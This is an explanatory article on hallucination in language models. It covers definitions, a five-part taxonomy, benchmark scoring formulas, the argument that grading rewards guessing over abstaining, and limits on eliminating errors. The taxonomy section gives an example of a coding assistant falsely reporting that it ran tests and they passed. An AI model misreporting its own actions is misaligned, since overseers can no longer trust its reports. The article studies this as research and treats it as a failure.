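# Hallucination in language models: what has improved, what has not, and whether it is one problem

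## What counts as a hallucination, and how is it measured?

A hallucination is a plausible but false or unsupported statement that a language model presents as true. Language models are programs that produce text, and the best known run chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A model may give the wrong date of birth for a minor politician or cite a court case that doesn't exist. Readers find these errors hard to catch because they are written as fluently and confidently as true statements.

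Developers build a language model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, they take a very large body of text, cut it into tokens (words or pieces of words), and adjust the model's internal numbers, its parameters, so that it assigns a high probability to whichever token actually comes next. For a text of tokens x₁ to x_T, they minimise the quantity

L = −Σ log p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1})

which grows large when the model gives a low probability to the token that the author in fact wrote. Nothing in the formula refers to whether the author was right. To write, the program draws a token from its predicted probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the step.

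The second stage is post-training. Developers show the model examples of good answers, then have people or automatic checkers score the model's own answers. The developers adjust the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. This stage turns a text predictor into an assistant that answers questions. Developers can also teach the model to decline to answer at this stage, though they may fail to do so.

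A model can complete a sentence about an obscure quantity fluently but falsely. Suppose it has to complete "The higher heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, is". From the patterns of technical English, it can predict that a number comes next, probably with two digits and probably with a decimal place. Only the exact digits depend on the fact. Such patterns recur throughout the training text, while the fact may appear in only a handful of tables. A model that has learned the patterns but not the digits still assigns a probability to every digit, and the program still draws one. Post-training can make "I don't know" the more likely continuation, though a grading scheme that gives no credit for that reply works against this.

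### The word and its rivals

In this definition, "plausible" excludes gibberish, and "presents as true" excludes fiction written on request and guesses that the model labels as guesses. "Unsupported" includes some true statements. For example, a model might credit a correct finding to a paper that never reported it, which gives the reader a bad reason to believe the finding.

An older vocabulary comes from research on automatic summarisation. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, called an error intrinsic when the summary misrepresents the document and extrinsic when it adds something not in the document. If an article says that a bridge opened in 1932 and the summary gives 1923, the error is intrinsic. If the summary adds the name of the architect, which the article never gives, the error is extrinsic, even if the name is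 correct. When researchers applied the terms to chat assistants, which often have no source document, many began using "intrinsic" for contradicting the prompt and "extrinsic" for contradicting facts about the world. Adding the architect's correct name is an extrinsic error under the first usage but not the second, so readers need to know which usage applies to interpret a figure for "extrinsic hallucination".

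The word "hallucination" has critics too. In psychiatry it means perceiving something that is not there, and a language model answering a question perceives nothing. Some writers prefer "confabulation", the neurologists' term for false memories that some patients with brain damage produce without intending to deceive. In a *Nature* paper on detecting hallucinations, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) gave the word a narrower and more useful meaning. They define a confabulation as a hallucination whose content is arbitrary, so that it changes when the same question is asked again. This can be tested by asking a model for the same person's birthday ten times. Ten different dates indicate a confabulation, while the same wrong date every time indicates another kind of error.

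In *ChatGPT is bullshit*, the philosophers Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) reject both words. They take the term "bullshit" from Harry Frankfurt, who distinguished the liar, who keeps track of the truth in order to hide it, from the bullshitter, who does not care whether what he says is true. They argue that a system designed to produce human-sounding text has no concern for truth, and that it produces true and false sentences by the same process. On this view, calling only the false ones hallucinations wrongly suggests that the system malfunctioned when it produced them.

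This is a fair description of the pretraining formula. It fits post-training less well, since developers do reward correct answers there, and some models now decline most of the hard questions they would otherwise get wrong. Hicks and his co-authors could reply that rewarding a model for correct output doesn't make it care about the truth, and that may be right as a claim about minds. But someone deciding whether to rely on an answer needs to know whether the model's confidence rises and falls with its chance of being right, which can be measured.

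### Five working kinds

Falsehoods from language models reach the reader in much the same prose, but they arise in different situations. A working division into five kinds keeps those situations apart:

- Knowledge-gap error: a wrong guess about a fact that the model never learned or learned only faintly. Asked for the heating value of coal coke, a model answers 28.0, and the correct figure is 24.8.
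- Learned falsehood: a false belief absorbed from training text and repeated consistently. A model states that people use only a tenth of their brains, as a great many people have written.
- Faithfulness error: a statement that contradicts or goes beyond the source the model was given. A discharge letter prescribes a drug for seven days and the model's summary says ten.
- Reasoning error: a wrong result from a faulty calculation or inference, with no fact missing. A model copies every line of an invoice correctly and adds them up wrongly.
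- False report of action: a claim by the model to have done something that it did not do. A coding assistant writes that it ran the tests and that they all passed, when it never ran them.

The boundaries between the five kinds are not sharp. A reader can't tell from a single wrong answer whether the model recalled a fact poorly or repeated a common myth, and one reply can contain several kinds. Whether the five share a cause is an open question, and dividing them this way doesn't depend on the answer.

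Not everyone would count all five as hallucinations. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) defines a hallucination as an output supported by neither the documents in front of the model nor the knowledge stored in its parameters. It excludes reasoning errors, such as "1+1=3", and errors caused by stale training data or a search tool that fetches the wrong page, because these failures involve different abilities and need separate tests. It also expresses doubt about faithfulness errors, because whether a model keeps to a supplied document depends partly on how well it follows the instruction to do so. A faithfulness test therefore measures instruction-following along with any tendency to invent. The choice of definition affects how much progress is recorded, since a developer who halves the rate of arithmetic errors has reduced hallucination under the broad definition but not under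 *HALLUHARD*'s.

### Tests that ask for facts from memory

The simplest way to measure hallucination is to ask a model questions with known answers without letting it look anything up. AA-Omniscience, which the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched in November 2025, does this with specialist-level questions. The original set had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025).

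An automated agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources and then revised them. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many right answers, so the agent narrowed it to ask for a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It discarded a question about when a page of Python documentation was last modified, because the answer concerns the page rather than the subject. Every question calls for a short, exact answer such as a name, a date or a number. The team also tried the questions on models from many laboratories to keep the set hard, so a model's error rate on these questions is not its error rate on everyday ones.

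During the test, the model has no search tool or documents. It is told to answer only if confident, since abstaining (declining to answer) is better than being wrong. The test therefore measures how the model behaves after a reminder to be careful, which ordinary users seldom give.

A second language model then sorts each reply into one of four grades. For the coal coke question, "24.8" is correct and "25" is partially correct, being accurate but not to the decimal place requested. "28.0" is incorrect. A reply that the model is not certain of the value without checking a table counts as not attempted. If c, p, i and a stand for the numbers of correct, partial, incorrect and abstaining replies, three scores follow:

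- accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)
- hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)
- net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

Jackson and colleagues called the last of these the Omniscience Index; the company now calls it the net score.

The hallucination rate measures how often a model gave a wrong answer, rather than a partial answer or an admission of ignorance, when it failed to give the correct one. Readers easily mistake it for the share of the model's answers that are false, but it leaves out every question the model got right. In the launch results, Jackson and colleagues put the accuracy of Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, at 16% and its hallucination rate at 26%, among the lowest they measured. Yet for every 100 questions, the model gave about 22 wrong answers (26% of the 84 it did not get right) and only 16 right ones.

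The net score subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one. A model with a chance q of being right gains q − (1 − q), or 2q − 1, on average by answering and nothing by abstaining, so answering raises its expected score whenever q is above one half. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), which announced the test, presents this penalty as a remedy for conventional grading, under which an attempt can raise the score but never lower it. But a program that declined every question would score 0, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models in the first round. In that round, one model attempted only 42% of the questions, and the others all attempted at least 65%.

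### One hundred questions, two models

A single score can leave out much of how a model performs. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the results page for the revised test of October 2026, gives Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 an accuracy of 68% and a net score of 46. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the model gets 22 of every 100 questions wrong and declines or only partly answers the other 10. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions it didn't get right, which is 22 out of 32, or about 69%.

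Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate on the same page, 4%. The three highest net scores, 54, 48 and 46, all belong to other models, so Argon's net score can be no higher than 46. With a 4% hallucination rate, its accuracy can therefore be at most about 48%. At that accuracy, out of every 100 questions, Argon would get 48 right and 2 wrong and decline 50, and its net score would equal Fable's.

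| Per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Declined or partial | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (at its ceiling) | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% | 46 |

Fable gives 20 more correct answers than Argon, but also 20 more wrong ones. Which is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If each wrong answer cancels k correct ones, Fable scores 68 − 22k and Argon scores 48 − 2k. These are equal only at k = 1, the value used in the net score. For someone brainstorming names for a pub quiz, k is close to zero and Fable is clearly better. For a pharmacist checking doses, k might be 3 or far more, and at k = 3 Fable scores 2 and Argon scores 42.

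Artificial Analysis weights the answers differently in its general ranking of models, the Intelligence Index. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy contributes up to 10 of the index's 100 points, and one minus the hallucination rate contributes up to 5. On the counts above, Fable would get about 8.4 of those 15 points and Argon 9.6. With the same answers, Fable therefore leads on accuracy, the two models tie on net score, and Argon leads on index points.

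A model can also avoid both extremes. Gemini 4 Carbon, also from Google, has the highest net score on the page, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. Those figures imply about 59 right answers and 5 wrong ones, which is nine fewer right answers than Fable and about seventeen fewer wrong ones.

Some of Fable's 68 right answers and some of its 22 wrong ones may have come from an Opus model, because Anthropic routes requests that its safety filters flag to another of its models. Artificial Analysis (2026), reporting on Fable 5.1 in September, found that the substitutes, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5, produced about 4% of the output across the Intelligence Index as it then stood. That share is for the whole index, not AA-Omniscience alone. For the earlier Fable 5, Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded such a switch in about 8% of tasks, mostly on scientific questions, and named AA-Omniscience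 among the tests affected. The substitutes' share is probably too small to change the comparison with Argon.

Comparing scores from the two versions of the test is a more serious mistake. For version 1.1, Artificial Analysis removed the 600 questions it had made public and those that most models already answered correctly. It added new questions and corrected others that were ambiguous or wrong. It also cut the set from 6,000 questions to 3,000 and changed the language model that grades the answers.

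Removing questions that a model answers correctly lowers its accuracy and usually its net score. It doesn't change the hallucination rate, which is calculated only over questions the model did not answer correctly. Most models scored lower on the new version because the questions had changed, but Fable 5.1 scored higher. In September, it had an accuracy of 67.2% and a hallucination rate of 72.6% on the old questions, for a net score of about 43. The same model scored 46 on the new version a month later, so the increase does not mean the model improved.

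Artificial Analysis again published some of the questions in the new set, so a developer could train a model on them. It compared net scores on the public and private questions for 86 models and found a correlation of 0.991 and an average difference of 0.2 points. At the launch of version 1.1, the public questions were therefore not noticeably easier for the models as a group. This doesn't rule out that an individual model was trained on them, and the comparison will need to be repeated as new models arrive.

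SimpleQA Verified is a similar test with less specialised questions. Google researchers released it in 2025, drawing 1,000 short factual questions from the 4,326 in OpenAI's SimpleQA. They removed near-duplicates and doubtful answers and balanced the topics. As in AA-Omniscience, the model works without tools and may decline to answer. The main score is an F-score, the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. For N questions, with c correct and i incorrect answers, it equals 2c / (N + c + i).

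A wrong answer lowers the F-score by enlarging the denominator, which reduces the score less than subtraction would. A guess raises the F-score whenever its chance of being right exceeds half the current score. A model at 70% therefore gains from a guess that has more than a 35% chance of being right, whereas under the net score the chance must exceed 50%. The Fable and Argon counts in the table would no longer tie under the F-score, with Fable at about 72% and Argon at about 64%.

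These tests forbid search because short questions with one indisputable answer become easy once a model can look them up. Fan and colleagues note that GPT-5 with its reasoning mode and web search reached 95.1% on the original SimpleQA, where an estimated 3% of the reference answers are wrong, which leaves very little room for higher scores. Testing models from memory keeps the questions difficult, but the results give little idea of how a product with a search engine will perform.

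AA-Omniscience also doesn't distinguish between the five kinds of hallucination. Its grader looks only at the final answer, so a guess about an unknown fact and a myth learned from many web pages receive the same mark. Telling them apart would require asking each question several times, but the benchmark scores a single pass. Jackson and colleagues defend this because ten repeat runs on a sample of models gave almost identical totals. That is a good reason to trust the total, but individual answers could still change from run to run.

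### Tests that check an answer against a source

Measuring faithfulness errors requires a different test, because the model's output is checked against a document rather than against facts about the world. Vectara has run the best-known such test since 2023. It gives each model a document and asks for a summary that uses only the document's contents. A classifier that Vectara trained then labels each summary as consistent or inconsistent with the document. The hallucination rate is the share of summaries labelled inconsistent, so the denominator is the number of summaries rather than the number of questions missed.

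The test checks statements only against the document, so it counts a true statement from outside the document as an error but not a false statement copied faithfully from it. A low rate on this test therefore gives no information about what a model knows. The results also depend heavily on the classifier, which can miss a subtle distortion or wrongly flag a fair paraphrase. In late 2025 Vectara replaced its original short documents with longer and harder ones, so rates from before and after that change are not comparable. The same is true of the two versions of AA-Omniscience.

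Summarizing is a small part of what people now ask models to do, and some newer tests look for faithfulness errors in longer work. In one, built on tasks from the legal software company Harvey, Artificial Analysis has models prepare legal documents and checks each one against the files supplied for the task. A single material hallucination reduces the task's score to zero, however good the rest of the document is.

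Google DeepMind's FACTS suite, published in December 2025, combines four tests. One requires the model to answer factual questions from memory, another requires it to research answers with a search tool, and a third asks about images. The fourth, Grounding, supplies a long document and a request, and language models judge whether the response is based entirely on the document. Grounding also disqualifies responses that do not properly address the request, because a model could otherwise get full marks for a response too empty to contain anything false. The suite reports a score for each test and an average over all four. The average is convenient for ranking, but anyone interested in a particular kind of error needs the separate scores, because a model with a good memory and poor grounding can get the same average as one with the opposite strengths.

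Fan and colleagues' HalluHard test comes closer to how people use an assistant for research. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A second language model plays the user and writes two follow-up questions, each based on the conversation so far, so every conversation has three turns. Every question comes with an instruction to support factual claims with citations in the text.

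The judging program then extracts individual claims that carry a citation, searches the web for each source, and reads its full text, including PDF files. It checks whether the cited source exists, and then whether the source supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. For example, the program caught a sentence that described SimpleQA as covering time-sensitive knowledge. The SimpleQA paper is real and the citation was correct, but the benchmark requires answers that do not change over time. A judge that looked only at titles or search snippets could have missed this error.

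The hallucination rate on HalluHard is the number of hallucinated claims divided by the number of claims the judge could extract and verify. A refusal contains no such claims, so it adds to neither number. HalluHard samples five claims from each response to keep long answers from dominating. Programming answers seldom cite anything, so the judge checks them for packages, functions and arguments that do not exist, and marks the whole response as hallucinated if it finds any. The published average over the four domains therefore mixes a share of claims with a share of responses.

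To test HalluHard's judge, two postgraduates checked more than 120 claims from ten answers to research questions. They agreed with each other 93.5% of the time on whether the cited source existed and 92.5% of the time on whether it supported the claim. The judge matched their consensus 97.0% and 87.9% of the time, respectively, so it is dependable on whether a source exists and somewhat less so on whether the source supports the claim. A difference of a few points between two models on HalluHard is therefore weak evidence that one hallucinates less than the other, but a gap of thirty points is much stronger evidence.

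The choice of test can change the result much more than that. Fan and colleagues report that GPT-5 family models without web access hallucinate at rates of around 1% on LongFact, an older test of long answers about well-documented topics. On HalluHard, GPT-5 without web access averaged 71.8%. Both figures measure the share of false or unsupported material in long answers, and the models are closely related. But the tests differ in how obscure their questions are, and HalluHard requires statements to be supported by a citation, while LongFact requires only that they be true.

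None of these tests can detect false reports of action, such as a statement that the model ran code when it did not. A grader cannot check such a statement with a reference answer, a document or a search engine, and instead needs a log of what the system did to compare with the model's account.

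## Why do language models state falsehoods, and must they?

The training text of a language model contains many false statements, and models repeat some of them. But models also make errors that nobody wrote, such as giving a wrong birthday for an obscure person. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models would make such errors even if every sentence in the training text were true. On their account, pretraining produces models that guess, and post-training fails to stop the guessing because the tests that developers compete on reward it. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI. A revised version appeared in *Nature* in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

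### Producing valid statements is harder than recognising them

A language model that answers "I don't know" to everything never states a falsehood, and neither does one that only recites error-free training documents. Both predict text poorly, because people keep writing true things that the training documents do not contain. A proof that models err therefore has to use the fact that developers train them to predict text well.

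Kalai and colleagues start from a simpler task, which they call Is-It-Valid. They divide all the plausible statements on some subject into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. They then toss a coin to choose a set and draw a statement from it. Common valid statements are more likely to be drawn, as in ordinary text, while all errors are equally likely. The task is to tell which set the statement came from.

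Any language model can serve as a judge for this task, because it assigns a probability to every statement. The judge accepts a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. Write err_iiv for the share of statements that this judge gets wrong, and err for the share of the model's own output that is false. Kalai and colleagues prove that

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

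The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more possible wrong outputs than right ones. The term δ measures how far the model's output departs from ordinary text in one respect.

The proof treats the judge's two kinds of mistake separately. Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the examiner's draws, because half of her draws are errors and she spreads them evenly. The judge accepts an error only if the model writes it with a probability above 1/|E|, so each accepted error is more than twice as common in the model's output as in the examiner's draws. Now suppose the judge rejects valid statements that together make up a share r of ordinary text, and so r/2 of the examiner's draws. The statements the judge rejects, which are those the model writes with a probability of at most 1/|E|, then make up a share of the model's output that is within δ of r. Valid statements can account for at most |V|/|E|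 of the output in this group, because there are only |V| of them, so the rest of the group's share must be errors.

Suppose a person's birthday appears nowhere in the training text. Of the 365 possible dates, 364 are wrong. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects them all. It correctly rejects every error but also rejects every valid statement, which makes err_iiv one half. Here δ is zero, and the inequality gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

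In general, δ is calculated from the statements to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|. It is the difference between their share of the model's output and their share of ordinary text. Kalai and colleagues call δ a measure of calibration and compare it to checking whether a weather forecaster's average chance of rain matches the share of days on which it rained. Requiring a small δ is a weak condition, since a model that gives every statement the same probability meets it even if it has learned nothing. δ also concerns how often people write something, whereas calibration usually means how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right.

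Ordinary pretraining keeps δ small. Suppose the statements in the collection make up 60% of a model's output but only 50% of real text. If we multiply the model's probabilities for those statements by a factor s, then rescale all the probabilities to add up to one, the slope of the pretraining loss with respect to s at s = 1 is 0.60 − 0.50, which is δ. Reducing s slightly would therefore lower the loss. Training minimises the loss, so it should remove such a mismatch in any model flexible enough to make this adjustment. As indirect support, Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The pretrained model's confidence closely matched its accuracy, and the match was worse after reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that uses rewards.

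### Facts that follow no pattern

The inequality sets a substantial minimum error rate only where valid statements are hard to tell from errors. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, so spellings can be judged with few mistakes and the minimum is low. Birthdays follow no such pattern, so knowing a thousand of them does not help predict the next. Kalai and colleagues model such cases as "arbitrary facts", in which each question has one correct answer, drawn at random and independently of all other answers.

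Nothing in training depended on the correct answers to questions that the training text leaves unanswered, so we can imagine someone drawing those answers at random after training ended. The judge is then right about them only half the time on average, whatever the model learned. Its overall misclassification rate is therefore roughly half the chance that the next fact in ordinary text is one the training text never stated. Statisticians call this chance the missing mass.

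Nobody can count unseen facts directly, but in 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a way to estimate their share, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. When you remove a random example from the training text, its fact is new to someone who has read only the rest only if it appeared exactly once. The chance of this is the share of examples whose fact appears exactly once. The next example from the same source should contain a new fact about as often.

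Kalai and colleagues call this share the singleton rate:

sr = (number of facts that appear exactly once) / N

Here N is the number of training examples, and an example that says "I don't know" does not count as an appearance of the fact. In the arbitrary-facts model, with a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here min|E| is the smallest number of wrong answers for any question. The 2 above it is the number of valid replies to each question, the correct answer and "I don't know". The √N term allows for chance in which examples ended up in the training text.

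Suppose that 20% of 100 million birthday statements concern a birthday that appears only once. Each person has 364 wrong dates, so the second term is 2/364, or about 0.005. The natural logarithm of 100 million is about 18.4, so the third term is about 145.5/10,000, or 0.015. The error rate is then at least 0.18 − δ. Kalai and colleagues ignore the corrections and summarise this as "at least 20%", which is reasonable for a very large collection. With one million statements, the bound is only 0.08 − δ, and with 100,000 it is negative and therefore uninformative.

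A calibrated model can come close to this minimum. Kalai and colleagues construct one that memorises every answer in its training text. On other questions, it answers "I don't know" as often as ordinary writers do, and otherwise picks an answer at random. In the birthday example, it errs at most 20.1% of the time. This model gets every once-mentioned birthday right, so the theorem does not imply that models get singletons wrong. The theorem uses singletons only to estimate how many facts the training text left out.

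The construction also helps explain why adding "I don't know" to the training text would not solve the problem. People write those words when they don't know something. A calibrated model copies how often they do so, whether or not the model itself knows the answer.

### Testing the singleton bound

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, ran the first experimental test of this relationship. They used bigram models, which are very simple models that predict each item from the one before it. They trained these on records from the film database IMDb, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. By varying how often they repeated each record, they could set the share of facts that appear only once anywhere from 0% to 100%. Each model trained on 10,000 records and then generated 10,000 of its own.

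The share of false records rose in a nearly straight line, from about 0% when no fact appeared only once to about 50% when every fact did. The theorem predicts a rise, but this one was only half as large as a perfectly calibrated model would have to show, because miscalibration also rose with the share of once-only facts and loosened the bound. Miao and Kearns found that the exact relationship changed with the type and size of the model, so they treat the bound as a qualitative guide. An estimate that 20% of facts appear once is therefore not enough to predict a 20% hallucination rate.

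They also fine-tuned existing language models, training them further on a small set of written biographies. The models hallucinated less when fewer facts appeared only once. Repeating as little as 5% of the training examples reduced hallucination by up to 40% without lowering accuracy, and the reduction was statistically significant in six of the eight set-ups. Repetition makes the model overconfident about some facts it has learned well, which leaves less probability for invented ones. This supports the theorem's conclusion that a model can make fewer errors by being less well calibrated. It also gives developers a reason to reconsider the common practice of deleting duplicates from training text.

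The experiments did not involve pretraining a large model on ordinary web text, where nobody controls how often each fact appears and the same fact appears in many wordings. They are also not fully independent of the original work, since Kalai and Vempala, who proved the original bound, were the paper's two reviewers. In the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues say that this follow-up work "largely corroborates" their result. That fairly describes the trend, but the bigram models produced far fewer errors than the singleton rate alone would suggest.

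### When the fact is not missing

Even when no facts are missing, a model can fail to recognise valid statements because it represents the task badly. Older trigram models, for example, predicted each word from only the two words before it. To continue "She lost it and was completely out of", such a model uses only "out of", so it cannot choose between "her mind" and "his mind". If half the sentences begin with "She" and half with "He", it gets at least half of them wrong, however much text it trains on.

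Current models have a related difficulty with letters. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials it answered 2 or 3, although the correct answer is 1. The model receives the word as tokens such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", so it has no direct access to the individual letters. A model that first spelled out the word counted correctly. The question contained the necessary information, so learning more facts would not have helped.

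A simpler cause is errors in the training text, which models learn. Kalai and colleagues offer no theorem for this case because the mechanism is obvious, and they note that post-training reduces some common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Some models may also get a question wrong because they have seen few like it in training. Kalai and colleagues give the example of whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier.

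Some questions are too hard for any practical computer. For example, nobody can decrypt a message from a secure cipher better than chance without the key. A calibrated model trained on text in which every decryption is correct will still produce decryptions of new messages, and nearly all of them will be wrong, because it cannot distinguish correct decryptions from incorrect ones. A model could avoid these errors by responding that it cannot decrypt the message.

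No single remedy works for all of these causes. More training text may supply a missing birthday, but it doesn't help a model whose input isn't divided into letters, and it could reinforce a popular myth.

Invented references to books and articles are an awkward case for the theory. Kalai and colleagues concede in the *Nature* version that a publication is often mentioned in several places, such as the author's web page, a publication server and journal references. The singleton rate should therefore be low, yet models are notorious for inventing references. This does not contradict the theorem, which gives only a minimum error rate. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. That may be true, but they do not measure how badly models represent references. Without such a measurement, errors can be attributed to the singleton rate when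 it is high and to a poor model when it is low, which makes this part of the theory hard to refute.

### Why post-training leaves the guesses in place

Nothing in these theorems forces developers to leave the guesses in after pretraining. Post-training can change how a model responds when it is unsure, and Kalai and colleagues blame grading for the fact that it often does not. Under binary grading, a correct answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and an abstention both earn nothing. The proof that this favours guessing takes two lines:

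- If a guess has a chance q of being right, it earns q points on average, while an abstention earns 0.
- Since q cannot be negative, guessing never scores worse than abstaining, and it scores better whenever q is above zero.

Even a blind guess at a birthday scores 1/365 of a point on average. The argument also applies to a model with a search engine, because guessing still raises its expected score when the search finds nothing.

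In mid-2025, Kalai and colleagues examined ten well-known benchmarks from four leaderboards and found that nine used binary grading. These include MMLU-Pro and GPQA, which are multiple-choice exams; SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can repair software; and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions. The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Its instructions give 3 or 4 points to a reply that does not help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as hallucinations. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score below a partly invented answer.

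For the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues tested whether accuracy scores would discourage a developer from adopting a simple remedy. They gave four models all the questions in OpenAI's SimpleQA test. With the remedy, a model wrote two separate answers and then judged whether they agreed. It gave the first answer if they did and abstained otherwise. The table gives the share of right answers they report. The share of wrong answers is that figure minus the reported net score, so it could be off by a percentage point because of rounding.

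| Percentage of questions | Right, without remedy | Right, with remedy | Wrong, without remedy | Wrong, with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 61 | 28 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 42 | 44 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 36 | 47 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 34 | 30 | 20 |

GPT-5 lost 7 right answers in every 100 questions and avoided 30 wrong ones. That would be a good trade for most uses, but the model would fall on an accuracy leaderboard. The same happened to all four models, so a developer judged by accuracy alone would have reason to reject the remedy. Kalai and colleagues propose that each question tell the model how the grader will treat errors and abstentions.

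The experiment confirms that the incentive exists but does not measure how much developers respond to it, and Kalai and colleagues mostly assert that leaderboard scores guide the choice of data and training methods. Developers also have reasons unrelated to leaderboards to avoid errors, such as the risk that customers will stop using an unreliable product. The survey is also more than a year old, and the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis gives some credit for a low hallucination rate, though less than for accuracy.

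### Is hallucination inevitable?

Several researchers have argued that no improvement in training or grading could eliminate hallucination. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) represent both a language model and the truth as computable functions, meaning rules that a computer program can follow to assign an answer to each question. They count every disagreement between the two as a hallucination. Learning theory shows that no model can learn all computable functions, so any model used as a general problem solver must hallucinate.

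Proofs of this type use a diagonal argument. We put the possible models in a numbered list and number the questions too. We then define the true answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the true answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's, and so on. Every model on the list is therefore wrong about at least one question.

The argument relies on defining the correct answers so that the models get some wrong, and it doesn't show how often a model will be wrong about the questions people ask. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept that some errors are unavoidable but deny that this explains the failures of practical systems. For example, a model could make infinitely many errors, all on questions more than a billion words long, which no user will ever type.

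Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, concludes from the theorem that a model cannot rid itself of hallucination by internal means such as step-by-step reasoning, and so needs outside help such as retrieval. Such help may well be useful, but the theorem is a poor reason for it, because a model joined to a fixed database is still a computable system and the diagonal argument applies to the pair as well.

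Other results concern a trade-off between avoiding errors and covering everything valid. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, and Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, study programs that see valid examples one at a time and must produce new ones without knowing the rule that makes an example valid. Suppose the examples so far are 2, 4, 8 and 16. The rule could be "powers of two" or "even numbers". A program that produces only powers of two makes no errors under either rule, but it never produces 6 or 10, which are valid if the rule is "even numbers". A program that produces 6 makes an error if the rule is "powers of two".

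More examples would settle this case, but the difficulty remains for broad classes of languages. As Kalai and colleagues summarise the two papers, any model that generalises beyond its training data will either produce invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output. The second failure, which researchers call mode collapse, may be acceptable in an assistant. An assistant doesn't need to be able to produce every true sentence, though one that covers very little would not be useful.

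Kalai and colleagues reject the claim that hallucination is inevitable. They describe a program that answers some questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. If the database is correct, the program never hallucinates. This doesn't refute the theorem of Xu and colleagues, who define hallucination as disagreement with the truth and count "I don't know" as a disagreement whenever an answer exists. The distinction between abstaining and stating a falsehood matters to users, because when a model abstains, they know to look elsewhere.

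A model that escapes the singleton bound by abstaining becomes less well calibrated as a text predictor, because it has to say "I don't know" much more often than the writers of its training text did. In the birthday example, an error rate of zero requires δ to be at least 0.18. Pretraining works against this kind of miscalibration, but post-training doesn't have to, so the *Nature* version says that a model with good post-training should be poorly calibrated in this sense. Such a model can still be well calibrated in the usual sense, with confidence that matches how often it is right.

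*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) points out that a model which gives every string of text some positive probability will occasionally produce a false one. This applies to most language models but is of little use to a user, so Kalai and Vempala set out to bound the rate of false statements. Their bound depends on further assumptions about how facts are distributed. *Innovation* (2026) shows that without one of these assumptions, a version of the bound no longer constrains the rate once the training text is large enough.

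The 2025 theorem on arbitrary facts also makes the simplifying assumptions that the training text contains no errors, that each fact has only one wording, and that users ask questions in the same proportions as they appear in the training text. Kalai and colleagues expect error rates to be higher where these assumptions fail. The theorem also assumes that answers are random, and error rates can be lower where that assumption fails. Many real facts are partly predictable. A person's name, for example, may suggest a country and a decade of birth, so a model can do better than chance on people it has never read about.

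The theorem also classifies each response as either valid or erroneous, so a long biography with one wrong date counts as an error, just as a wholly invented one does. The classification doesn't account for meaning that a question leaves unstated. If someone asks about "phones" but means landlines, an answer about mobile phones could be accurate and still mislead them.

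## How much have larger models helped?

Larger language models have more parameters and are usually trained on more text, both of which should reduce knowledge-gap errors. Larger models do answer more factual questions correctly, but they are not consistently better at declining questions they can't answer.

### Why size helps, and why the returns shrink

Each time a fact appears in the training text, training adjusts the parameters slightly in favour of the right words. These adjustments add up over thousands of appearances, but later training can overwrite the faint trace left by a single one. Training lowers the total prediction loss, so a small model's limited capacity goes first to whatever recurs most, such as grammar and famous names. A larger model has capacity left over for facts it has seen fewer times.

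More training text repeats some facts and adds new ones. Extra parameters can't supply facts missing from the text, and the singleton rate estimates how much is missing.

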